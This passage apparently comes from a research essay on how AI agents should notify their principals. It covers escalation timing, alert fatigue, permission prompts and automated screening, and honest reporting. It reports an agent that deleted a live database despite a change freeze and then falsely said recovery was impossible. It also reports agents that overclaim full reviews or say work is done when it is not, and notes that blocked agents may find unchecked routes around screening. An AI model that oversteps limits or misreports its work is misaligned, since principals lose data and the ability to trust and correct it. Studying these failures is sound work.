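| The first error | Minute 15 | Minute 55 | 5 minutes to spare |
| The conclusion that it was a mistake | Minute 35 | Minute 75 | 15 minutes too late |

To meet the earliest deadline, the agent must report deletions before it knows whether they were mistakes. This matches how a processor and a controller divide the work, with the processor reporting what happened and the controller judging how much it matters. A deadline that ran from the agent's own conclusion would also reward slow investigation, as the SEC's rule can. Consequences that the agent discovers later, such as the error at minute 10, need a separate deadline that runs from when the evidence arrives.

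A report this early will be incomplete, but the agent can send the cause and the list of affected services later, as the GDPR allows controllers to do. The first message should include the deadline for having the host restore the volume. Any update should refer to the first message so that the principal doesn't mistake it for news of another deletion.

If nobody acknowledges the notice, the agent needs a second route, and the recovery window limits how long it can wait before using it. Suppose the window is one hour and the principal has named a colleague on watch, who needs 15 minutes in all instead of 40. The agent must then contact the colleague by minute 45. If the list has two colleagues and the agent waits 30 minutes for each reply, the second colleague hears of the deletion at minute 60, just as the window closes. To leave that person 15 minutes, each wait can last at most 22.5 minutes.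 The agent would then call the first colleague before the principal normally reads messages, so a principal this slow shouldn't be first on the list for such deletions.

A missing acknowledgement is also a better reason to escalate than a response the agent considers inappropriate, which is the test Part 205 uses. Under that test, an agent could go over its principal's head whenever it disagreed with the reply. If the principal has read an accurate notice and answers "leave it deleted", the agent should accept that decision and not ask a colleague in the hope of a different one.

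## How many alerts can a person attend to?

Naming a recipient and a backup helps only if the person who gets the message reads it properly, which becomes less likely as the agent sends more messages. Hospitals have had this problem for decades because bedside monitors and prescribing software interrupt staff all day. People pay less attention to alerts when they receive many and most need no response, an effect hospitals call alert fatigue.

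Alert fatigue has two sources. One is volume, since a person has time to check only so many alerts, even if all of them matter. The other is irrelevance, since when few alerts matter, people learn that the next one is probably nothing. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites an international standard under which an alarm is actionable if it requires someone to intervene within a set time. Fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable in this sense.

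### Alarms and drug warnings in hospitals

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per patient per day, about one every eight minutes.

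Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose weak heart signal the monitor misread, produced 45% of these alarms, so the percentage might be quite different in another month.

Even a true alarm often needed no response. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored this alarm would have been right nearly every time but would have missed six patients whose lives were in danger.

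Prescribing software has a similar record. At a Belgian hospital, doctors who order two drugs with a very severe interaction must type a reason and a password to continue. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 such warnings in two years, of which doctors overrode 88.2%.

Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw a reason to step in for only 453, or 3.2%. Half of all the warnings concerned two blood thinners. The software searched the week before and after each prescription, so it warned doctors who were replacing one drug with the other. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of inattention. The pharmacists did find some real mistakes, though, and doctors accepted about four in five of their recommendations.

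*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate the possible causes, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit, on average, were 30% less likely to accept each reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

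People also didn't steadily get used to new reminders. The clinic network introduced six during the study, and responses to only one peaked early and then fell. That one was a flu-vaccine reminder, which becomes less relevant as the season goes on. Six reminders is a small sample and the study was observational, but the result suggests that a principal can keep responding to an agent's notices for a long time if the agent doesn't send too many at once or keep repeating them.

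### Why most alerts are false

An accurate filter can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest. On average it flags

0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 4.5 + 49.75 ≈ 54 actions,

and only 4.5 of these, or 8%, are harmful. The principal gets eleven false alarms for every real one.

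In the storage example, the agent would make its 1,000 deletions in 50 minutes. If the principal needs a minute to check each alert, checking all 54 would take longer than the run. Even without taking a break, the principal would fall behind, leaving less recovery time for every alert in the queue.

Making the filter more sensitive barely helps, whereas reducing its false alarms helps a great deal:

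| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 actions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 54 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 55 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 47% |

Without a filter, the principal would have to approve 1,000 actions, of which 0.5% are harmful. Many coding agents used to work roughly like this, asking before nearly every command that could change something.

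### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far of how well people review an agent's commands. Anthropic published it in August, when the company replaced most of its coding agent's permission prompts with an automated check.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

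Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed, and 110 got past both. Adding the testers' judgement to the check would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to only 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's results didn't change with session length.

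In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, which describe a whole piece of work before the agent starts. At some point, 62% of users have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it reported the results in an article explaining why customers should use it.

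A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so the 89% has to be weighed against how often the check blocks harmless commands. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that in 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The 97% approval rate is harder to interpret, for the same reason as the Belgian overrides. If only 5 in 1,000 commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all commands. People may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, even if they read it no more carefully than a command. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention, because people should have refused every one.

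### Evidence from other settings

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people considerably more alert. In this independent study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far.

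The prompts may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and there were only 18 of them. Developers see commands, which can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

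In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. From reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

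The study also found that the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of a growing backlog. This matters for the timing condition because a principal who gets more messages than they can handle may also read each one later. An agent that doubles its notices shouldn't assume that a half-hour response time will stay the same.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking people less often did not help in Yan's study. A model approved the actions it classified as safe for a second group, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10. All seven unauthorised actions were among the ten, so most of the prompts now deserved a refusal. This group blocked only 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts.

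Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. 84% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. But 36% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Removing harmless prompts saves time, but it doesn't make people good at judging the prompts that remain.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40%. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which saved them no attention because they still had to decide when the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about.

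Asking for approval of larger decisions is more promising. A plan gives the principal something to disagree with, such as the rule for choosing which storage volumes to delete. But the principal may treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent will do. Approval should therefore cover stated effects, such as "delete 7,332 files, all inside the old mirror" in the September case, and the agent should ask again if the effects turn out to be different.

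Prompts can also help people decide what to attend to. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The study recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. A principal in a hurry could then at least read the prompts for actions that aren't.

### Routine digests and urgent messages

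Notices that need no decision can go out in groups. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all the blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day wondering about them. Similarly, by sending a digest every 20 minutes, the storage agent sends six messages in a two-hour run instead of 2,400. Each digest should list only what is new, since repeats were one factor that made Ancker's clinicians less receptive to alerts.

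Urgent notices need a separate channel, such as a phone call, so that they don't wait among routine ones. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug warnings at the hospital where the software sorted warnings by severity, and 34% at the one where it didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the 100% rate suggests that the software may have made those warnings hard or impossible to override.

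The Belgian hospital sorted its warnings too, and doctors overrode most of those in the top category because few applied to the patient. A separate channel keeps people's attention only while most of its alerts matter. Knight Capital's 97 emails had the opposite problem, because they were very important but looked routine.

An agent can use the recovery window to decide what is urgent. A notice can wait for the next digest if the principal would still have time to undo the action after reading it. Otherwise the agent should send it at once through the urgent channel. The 20-minute digest is soon enough for the storage agent's 60-minute window, but if the window were 45 minutes, it would be too late for most of the volumes. The agent could instead send a digest every five minutes, but the principal would then get 24 messages in two hours and might stop reading them.

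This rule assumes the deletion is probably correct. If the agent has found signs of a mistake, it should report them separately even when the window is long, because the same mistake may be affecting other volumes.

### Screening by another model

Anthropic's automated check shows how a filter can keep false alarms low. It lets the agent freely read files and edit those inside the project. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to another model for review in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is deliberately set to flag too many actions rather than too few. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions to filter out false alarms.

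In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, those rates were 17% and 0.4%. If 5 in every 1,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would flag about 89 of the 1,000, and 5% of those flagged would be harmful. The two stages together would flag about 8, half of them harmful, but would miss about one more harmful action in every 2,000 actions.

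Most of those flagged actions never reach the user. The check blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user. This saves the user a lot of attention, but the agent may also find another route to the same harm that the check doesn't detect.

One objection is that screening only moves the judgement from a fallible person to a fallible model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check also receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the model to approve a command, but it also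 leaves out what the agent has found. If a folder listing had revealed the 614 junctions in the September case, the check wouldn't have received it.

A model that checks the agent's work may also share the agent's blind spots if the same company made both. A fault in a check used by millions of people affects all of them at once, while a tired reviewer endangers one project.

But the user's judgement was never as reliable as this objection implies. The choice is usually between a model that misses perhaps one in every six to nine dangerous commands and a person who, after an hour of prompts, may miss most of them. Anthropic concedes that the model's check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Screening makes that advice easier to follow, because someone with ten commands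 to read in a day can spend several minutes on each.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rarely have to intervene lose track of what the system is doing and, over time, lose the skill to judge it. This leaves them least prepared when the filter passes them something difficult. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue.

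Rotation and training seem worthwhile. Friction is less certain to help, because the Belgian doctors had to type a reason and a password to override a warning and still overrode nearly nine in ten. It probably works best on the few actions that nobody can undo. Principals could also test themselves, as Anthropic tested its paid reviewers, by having the software occasionally show a dangerous request that can't run. If they approve it, they know they have been getting too many prompts.

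### Interruption budgets

A developer can also limit questions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions per task. Confirmations that the rules of the job require, such as checking a customer's identity, don't count towards it. Once an agent has used up its budget, the system refuses further optional questions and the agent carries on without an answer.

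Two questions can take very different amounts of attention, so the researchers also gave each one a cost:

attention cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability.

A language model scores each question from 0 to 1 for reading effort and avoidability. Effort is 0 for a question that is easy to understand and answer, and 1 for a very difficult one. Avoidability is 0 when the agent needs the answer and only the user can give it, and 1 when there was no good reason to ask. For example, asking a customer to confirm the only order they have might score 0.2 for effort and 0.9 for avoidability, giving a total burden of 2.1. Asking whether they would accept a particular replacement might take the same effort but score 0.1 for avoidability, giving a burden of 1.3.

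To test the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation that scored higher on the measure more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of this effect came from how avoidable the questions were, and their length hardly mattered.

Zhang and colleagues then ran eight models on customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customer and revealed preferences only when asked. With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per task.

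| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost from a task score of 49.4 | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. The last column is a fairer measure and shows that, with one question per task, the agents lost half of what they gained from asking.

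Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%. A filter that estimated the value of each question before sending it didn't reduce the demand at all. A better method had the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the user had said and what its tools had found, then send, improve or drop the question. At the same budget, this cut the demand on attention by about another 13% and lowered the task score by less than one point. Without the record, the extra check made results slightly worse for the same amount of attention.

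The models differed widely in how useful their questions were. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The paper concludes that a model that asks good questions should have a larger budget. Budgets were less useful on research tasks, where the user held many separate clues. They reduced the demand on the user's attention by only about 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

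The simulated customers never got tired, so the experiment can't show whether people answer more carefully when they get fewer questions. The hospital evidence suggests they would. If so, each extra question makes a careful answer to the next one a little less likely. The formula for the escalation threshold omits this effect because it treats every question as an equal burden, and a budget roughly accounts for it.

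A strict budget would be dangerous if it covered every kind of question. A customer service agent that has run out of questions may order the wrong size, but a storage agent could delete a database because it used its last question on a file name. Actions on the principal's approval list should stay outside the budget, like the required confirmations in the experiment. When the agent is unsure about any other action and has no questions left, it should leave the volume unchanged and list it in the next digest.

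## What makes a report honest and understandable?

The fewer messages an agent sends, the more its principal relies on each one. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

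The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore databases. On 19 July, a day after announcing the loss, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

The agent's claim that recovery was impossible mattered more to what Lemkin should do next than anything else it told him. Someone who knows their data is recoverable restores it first and leaves everything else alone, but someone who believes it is gone starts rebuilding it. A false claim that recovery is impossible is also harder to detect than a false claim that it is possible. A principal who is told the data can be recovered will discover the error by trying, while one who is told it can't may never try before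 the recovery window closes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim that recovery is impossible.

Lemkin accused the agent of lying, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it did. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which suggests that it didn't know whether a rollback would work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, and that Lemkin had not published the whole conversation. Either way, the agent could have told him that it hadn't confirmed whether a rollback would work, and that he should find out before rebuilding anything.

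### Four ways a report can fail

Suppose a principal asks the storage agent to check 20 backups before it deletes anything. Its report could fail in four ways:

| Failing | What happened | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The agent concluded that one backup was damaged | "All 20 backups work" |
| Honest mistake | The agent misread the status of a damaged backup and concluded that it worked | "All 20 backups work" |
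| Overclaim | The agent opened 12 backups | "I opened all 20 backups" |
| Omission | The agent opened 12 backups, all of them sound | "I found no damaged backups" |

Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the agent judged to be true. An agent that opened 12 backups and reported opening 20 has overclaimed whether it lied or lost count, because only the execution record determines whether a statement is an overclaim.

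*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming in a way that doesn't require inferring intent. When an agent has left a review unfinished, its report counts as misleading if it claims full coverage or omits the gap. If the report discloses the gap, it counts as an admission, even though the work is just as incomplete.

Agents sometimes make claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed that the checker had looked at 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The agent had grounds to report only that the checker had run.

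### What counts as an honesty bug

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, want developers to test for dishonesty as they test for other software defects. They define an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the agent's own judgment when it makes the claim, in a situation that requires faithful communication. In symbols,

HB(x, y, j) = 1 if F(x) = 1 and there is a proposition p for which S(j_p, p) ≠ S(y, p),

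and HB = 0 otherwise. Here x is the task and its context, y is the agent's output, and j_p is the agent's final judgment about p. F(x) is 1 if the situation requires faithful communication and 0 if it doesn't. S is 1 if the judgment or output affirms p, and 0 if it denies p.

In their example, a developer tells an agent to run a test suite and report whether all the tests pass. One test fails, and the agent writes in its reasoning that the suite did not pass, but it reports "All tests passed." If p is the proposition that all tests passed, S(j_p, p) = 0 and S(y, p) = 1, so this is an honesty bug. A tester who had only the log and the report could tell that the report was false, but would have to judge its honesty "inconclusive". The verdict on the honesty of Replit's agent is also "inconclusive", unless someone has evidence of what it judged at the time.

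An agent playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf is not being dishonest when it claims to be a villager, because the game permits deception. A model is also not being dishonest if it cites a non-existent article that it judges to be real, or if it changes its conclusion before giving its final answer.

The definition also excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence, because the output has to affirm or deny p explicitly. This makes sense for a software test, since two explicit positions are easy to compare, whereas a tester would have to interpret what an agent meant by leaving something out.

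### Why a principal is owed more than that

The duty to inform in section 8.11 of the Restatement of Agency covers facts the principal needs, so an agent can breach it by staying silent. An agent that deleted a database and never mentioned it could breach this duty without having any honesty bugs.

Implied claims can mislead a principal just as badly. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project. It merged the code and passed 225 tests, but pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old version. A report can also mislead by leaving out how sure the agent is. An agent that is 60% sure nobody uses a volume, but writes that nobody uses it, hides the doubt that would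 have made the principal check.

A definition of dishonesty that covers omissions needs a limit, because every report leaves out almost everything the agent did. A workable limit is that the agent must include any fact that could change what the principal does while the principal can still act. Applying this limit takes more judgment than comparing two statements, so the narrower definition, which leaves out omissions, remains useful for automated tests.

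Because of this limit, an agent can also mention everything and still fail its principal. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a search returned only one of two matching records. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the final messages it sent after an irreversible cancellation, but by then the user could no longer choose between them.

### What a notice should contain

Hospitals have a standard format for urgent messages called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Staff at the health provider Kaiser Permanente adapted it from the US Navy. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *SBAR Tool* (2017), a nurse phones a doctor about a man who is pale, confused and complaining of chest pressure. She gives his recent history and vital signs, then says she suspects active bleeding but can't rule out a heart attack because two test results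 are missing. She asks for tests and for the doctor to come at once.

An agent's notice needs similar information, but it also has to account for the agent's own actions:

| Contents of a notice | Closest part of SBAR |
|---|---|
| What the agent did or is about to do, and when | Situation |
| What the action affects | Situation |
| Whether the principal authorised it | None |
| What someone can still undo, how, and until when | None |
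| What the agent knows and what it is assuming | Assessment |
| What decision it needs, and by when | Recommendation |
| Where to find the evidence | Background, in part |

SBAR has no lines for authorisation or undoing because a nurse is usually reporting a patient's condition, not something she did to him. Those lines may be the most important ones in an agent's report. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, recommends showing the time limit next to the undo button, such as "Undo available for 15 minutes". The principal also needs to know what they would lose by undoing the action. Replit's rollback, for example, discarded every change made since the chosen checkpoint.

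The request for a decision is easy to leave out or bury. *Communication between Dutch community nurses and general practitioners lacks structure* reports that nurses phoning doctors often began with the patient's background instead of a clear question. The American Hospital Association's guide *SBAR* advises staff not to skip the recommendation when they don't know what should happen next, because they can ask for help instead. An agent that doesn't know what to recommend can also ask for help.

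The evidence that SBAR makes patients safer is weaker than the format's popularity suggests. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini, 2025) combined 29 studies of SBAR and a close variant. It found fewer errors and better communication, but almost all the studies observed staff at a single point in time, so they couldn't show that the format caused the improvements.

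There is more direct evidence for requests that an agent sends before acting. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, consider an agent that wants to email a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices, and the user had said to send only totals. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

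| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

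Giving reviewers more information produced most of the improvement. Organising it better also seemed to help, but after adjustment the difference between the last two displays could have been anything from 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests.

### Two notices about the same deletion

At 14:00 the storage agent starts its run by deleting a volume called invoices-eu. At 14:10, after 200 deletions, the company's invoicing service reports that it can't find that volume. The agent stops the run. It has permission to delete volumes but not to restore them, so it writes to its principal. Each of the first two columns below is a complete notice, and every line in both is true.

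| True but useless | Lets the principal act | What the difference gives the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: Storage clean-up update | Subject: Decide by 14:55: restore invoices-eu? | A reason to open the message now |
| I have deleted 200 volumes. | At 14:00 I deleted the volume invoices-eu. | The name of the volume to restore |
| A service has reported an error. | Since 14:10 the invoicing service has been unable to find this volume. | An idea of who is suffering and how badly |
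| I followed the clean-up rule. | Your rule allowed the deletion, because nobody had logged in to the volume for 90 days. | A sign that the rule itself may be wrong |
| The host can restore deleted volumes for a limited time. | The host can restore it until 15:00. This takes five minutes, and I don't have permission to do it. | The deadline, and the knowledge that the agent won't do it |
| I am looking into the cause. | I think the deletion caused the error, but I haven't confirmed this. I haven't checked whether services use the other 199 volumes I deleted. I have stopped the run. | A list of what still needs checking, and assurance that the agent isn't deleting more |
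| Please let me know if you have any concerns. | Please restore all 200 volumes or only invoices-eu, or tell me to leave them deleted. I recommend restoring all 200. | A choice to make, with a recommendation |
| Details are in the log. | The deletion is entry 1 in the log, and the error is entry 214. | A way to check the agent's account in a minute |

Whichever message the agent sends, the principal reads it at 14:40. With the useful notice, they decide by 14:45 and have the volumes back at 14:50. With the other, they have 15 minutes to realise something is wrong, match the error to one of 200 deletions, look up the host's deadline and start the restoration. They might manage it, but a routine subject line gives them little reason to hurry.

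### Fast, short and plain

The useful notice leaves the cause of the error unconfirmed. Investigating for ten minutes would have used up all the principal's spare time and probably wouldn't have changed the recommendation. An agent in a hurry can leave gaps as long as it marks them, as the nurse did with the missing tests. But it shouldn't state guesses as facts, especially about what someone can still undo.

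A report can be short and still include everything important. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of 355,942 actions and found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions isn't a fault in itself, because few people want to hear about every file an agent opened. Only 1,148 of the actions (0.3%, or about one for every five sessions) matched the researchers' patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. An agent could therefore mention every one without making its reports much longer.

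A report should also describe departures from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A principal who approved the plan would have no reason to suspect a change.

Plain words help a principal understand an action, but they may not identify it precisely enough to reverse it. Yocco suggests "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco" instead of the software command. This works because it keeps the flight number. "I removed an old invoice folder" is also plain, but an engineer couldn't tell from it which of several volumes to restore. The agent should describe the effect in ordinary language and give the exact name beside it.

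### Apologies

Replit's agent apologised at length. It wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and violated Lemkin's trust, and it rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale when he asked. Tom's Hardware notes that it made its admissions "when pushed". These admissions did not help him recover the data, and their frankness may have made the false claim about the rollback more believable.

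Parts of a confession can be useful. An agent that admits to running commands without permission gives the principal a reason to restrict its access. Yocco's model apology for a mistaken $250 transfer has one short sentence of regret, followed by what went wrong, what the company has done about it and how to reach a person. If the recovery window is still open, the report can give the deadline and the decision needed before even that sentence of regret.

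### Correcting an early report

Agents that report quickly will sometimes be wrong, and they should correct themselves without waiting for the principal to notice. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which users had to challenge a claim before the agent admitted the problem. Resolving it typically took three messages from the user and about six minutes of agent time, not counting the time users took to reply. If the storage agent's principal took half an hour over each message, three would take 90 minutes, half an hour longer than the recovery window.

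An agent's correction should state what has changed, as the Air Force's do, and what still stands. One agent in the study created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The true total was 10. The agent had created the files, so withdrawing the whole report would also have been misleading. It also had to correct the project's status file, where anyone who picked up the work later would have found the wrong number.

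A correction has to reach everyone who received the original report. Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that nobody could reverse the Replit deletion. An agent can't retract a news article, but it can write to every colleague and other agent it told. It should also leave the original message in place and mark it as corrected, because someone who has already acted on it needs to see what changed.

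Corrections that shorten a deadline are the most urgent. Suppose the storage agent learns at 14:20 that the host keeps this type of volume for only 45 minutes. It should send something like this:

> My 14:10 message gave the wrong deadline. The host can restore invoices-eu only until 14:45, not 15:00. Please start the restoration by 14:40. I still recommend restoring all 200 volumes.

If this goes to the same inbox, the principal will normally read it at 14:50, five minutes after the window closes. The agent should phone instead. If the principal has already decided based on the wrong deadline, the agent should ask whether that decision still stands.

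## Do present agents report truthfully what they did?

A notice can include every item a principal needs and still mislead if it makes claims that the agent's execution record doesn't support. Several studies from 2026 compare agents' reports with those records. Most look at claims that work was finished, such as a review or a repair. There is less evidence on how agents report deletions and other acts that are hard to undo.

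### Claims to have reviewed everything

In their OverclaimBench test, Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five long but feasible review jobs. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, check a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next round of work. Each job involved 100 to 519 files and ended in a one-page brief. All the tools worked, and the files fit within the amount of text each model can take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

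Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That made 1,140 runs.

A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the results of any command run by the agent or a subagent, so one broad search could cover dozens of files. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of these they claimed a full review, in 213 they didn't mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it. So the reports on 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader.

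| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Of these, claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
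| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Opus 5 always addressed the incompleteness, either admitting or denying it.

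These counts also imply that at most 47% of the claims of full review were true, since agents made 775 such claims but touched every file in only 366 runs. A principal who read "I reviewed all the files" in this test would have been right slightly more often by assuming the claim was false than by believing it.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% that agents missed after touching every file. The misses came mainly from unread text, which the false claims hid. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their results and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their principals knew that someone still had to check the work.

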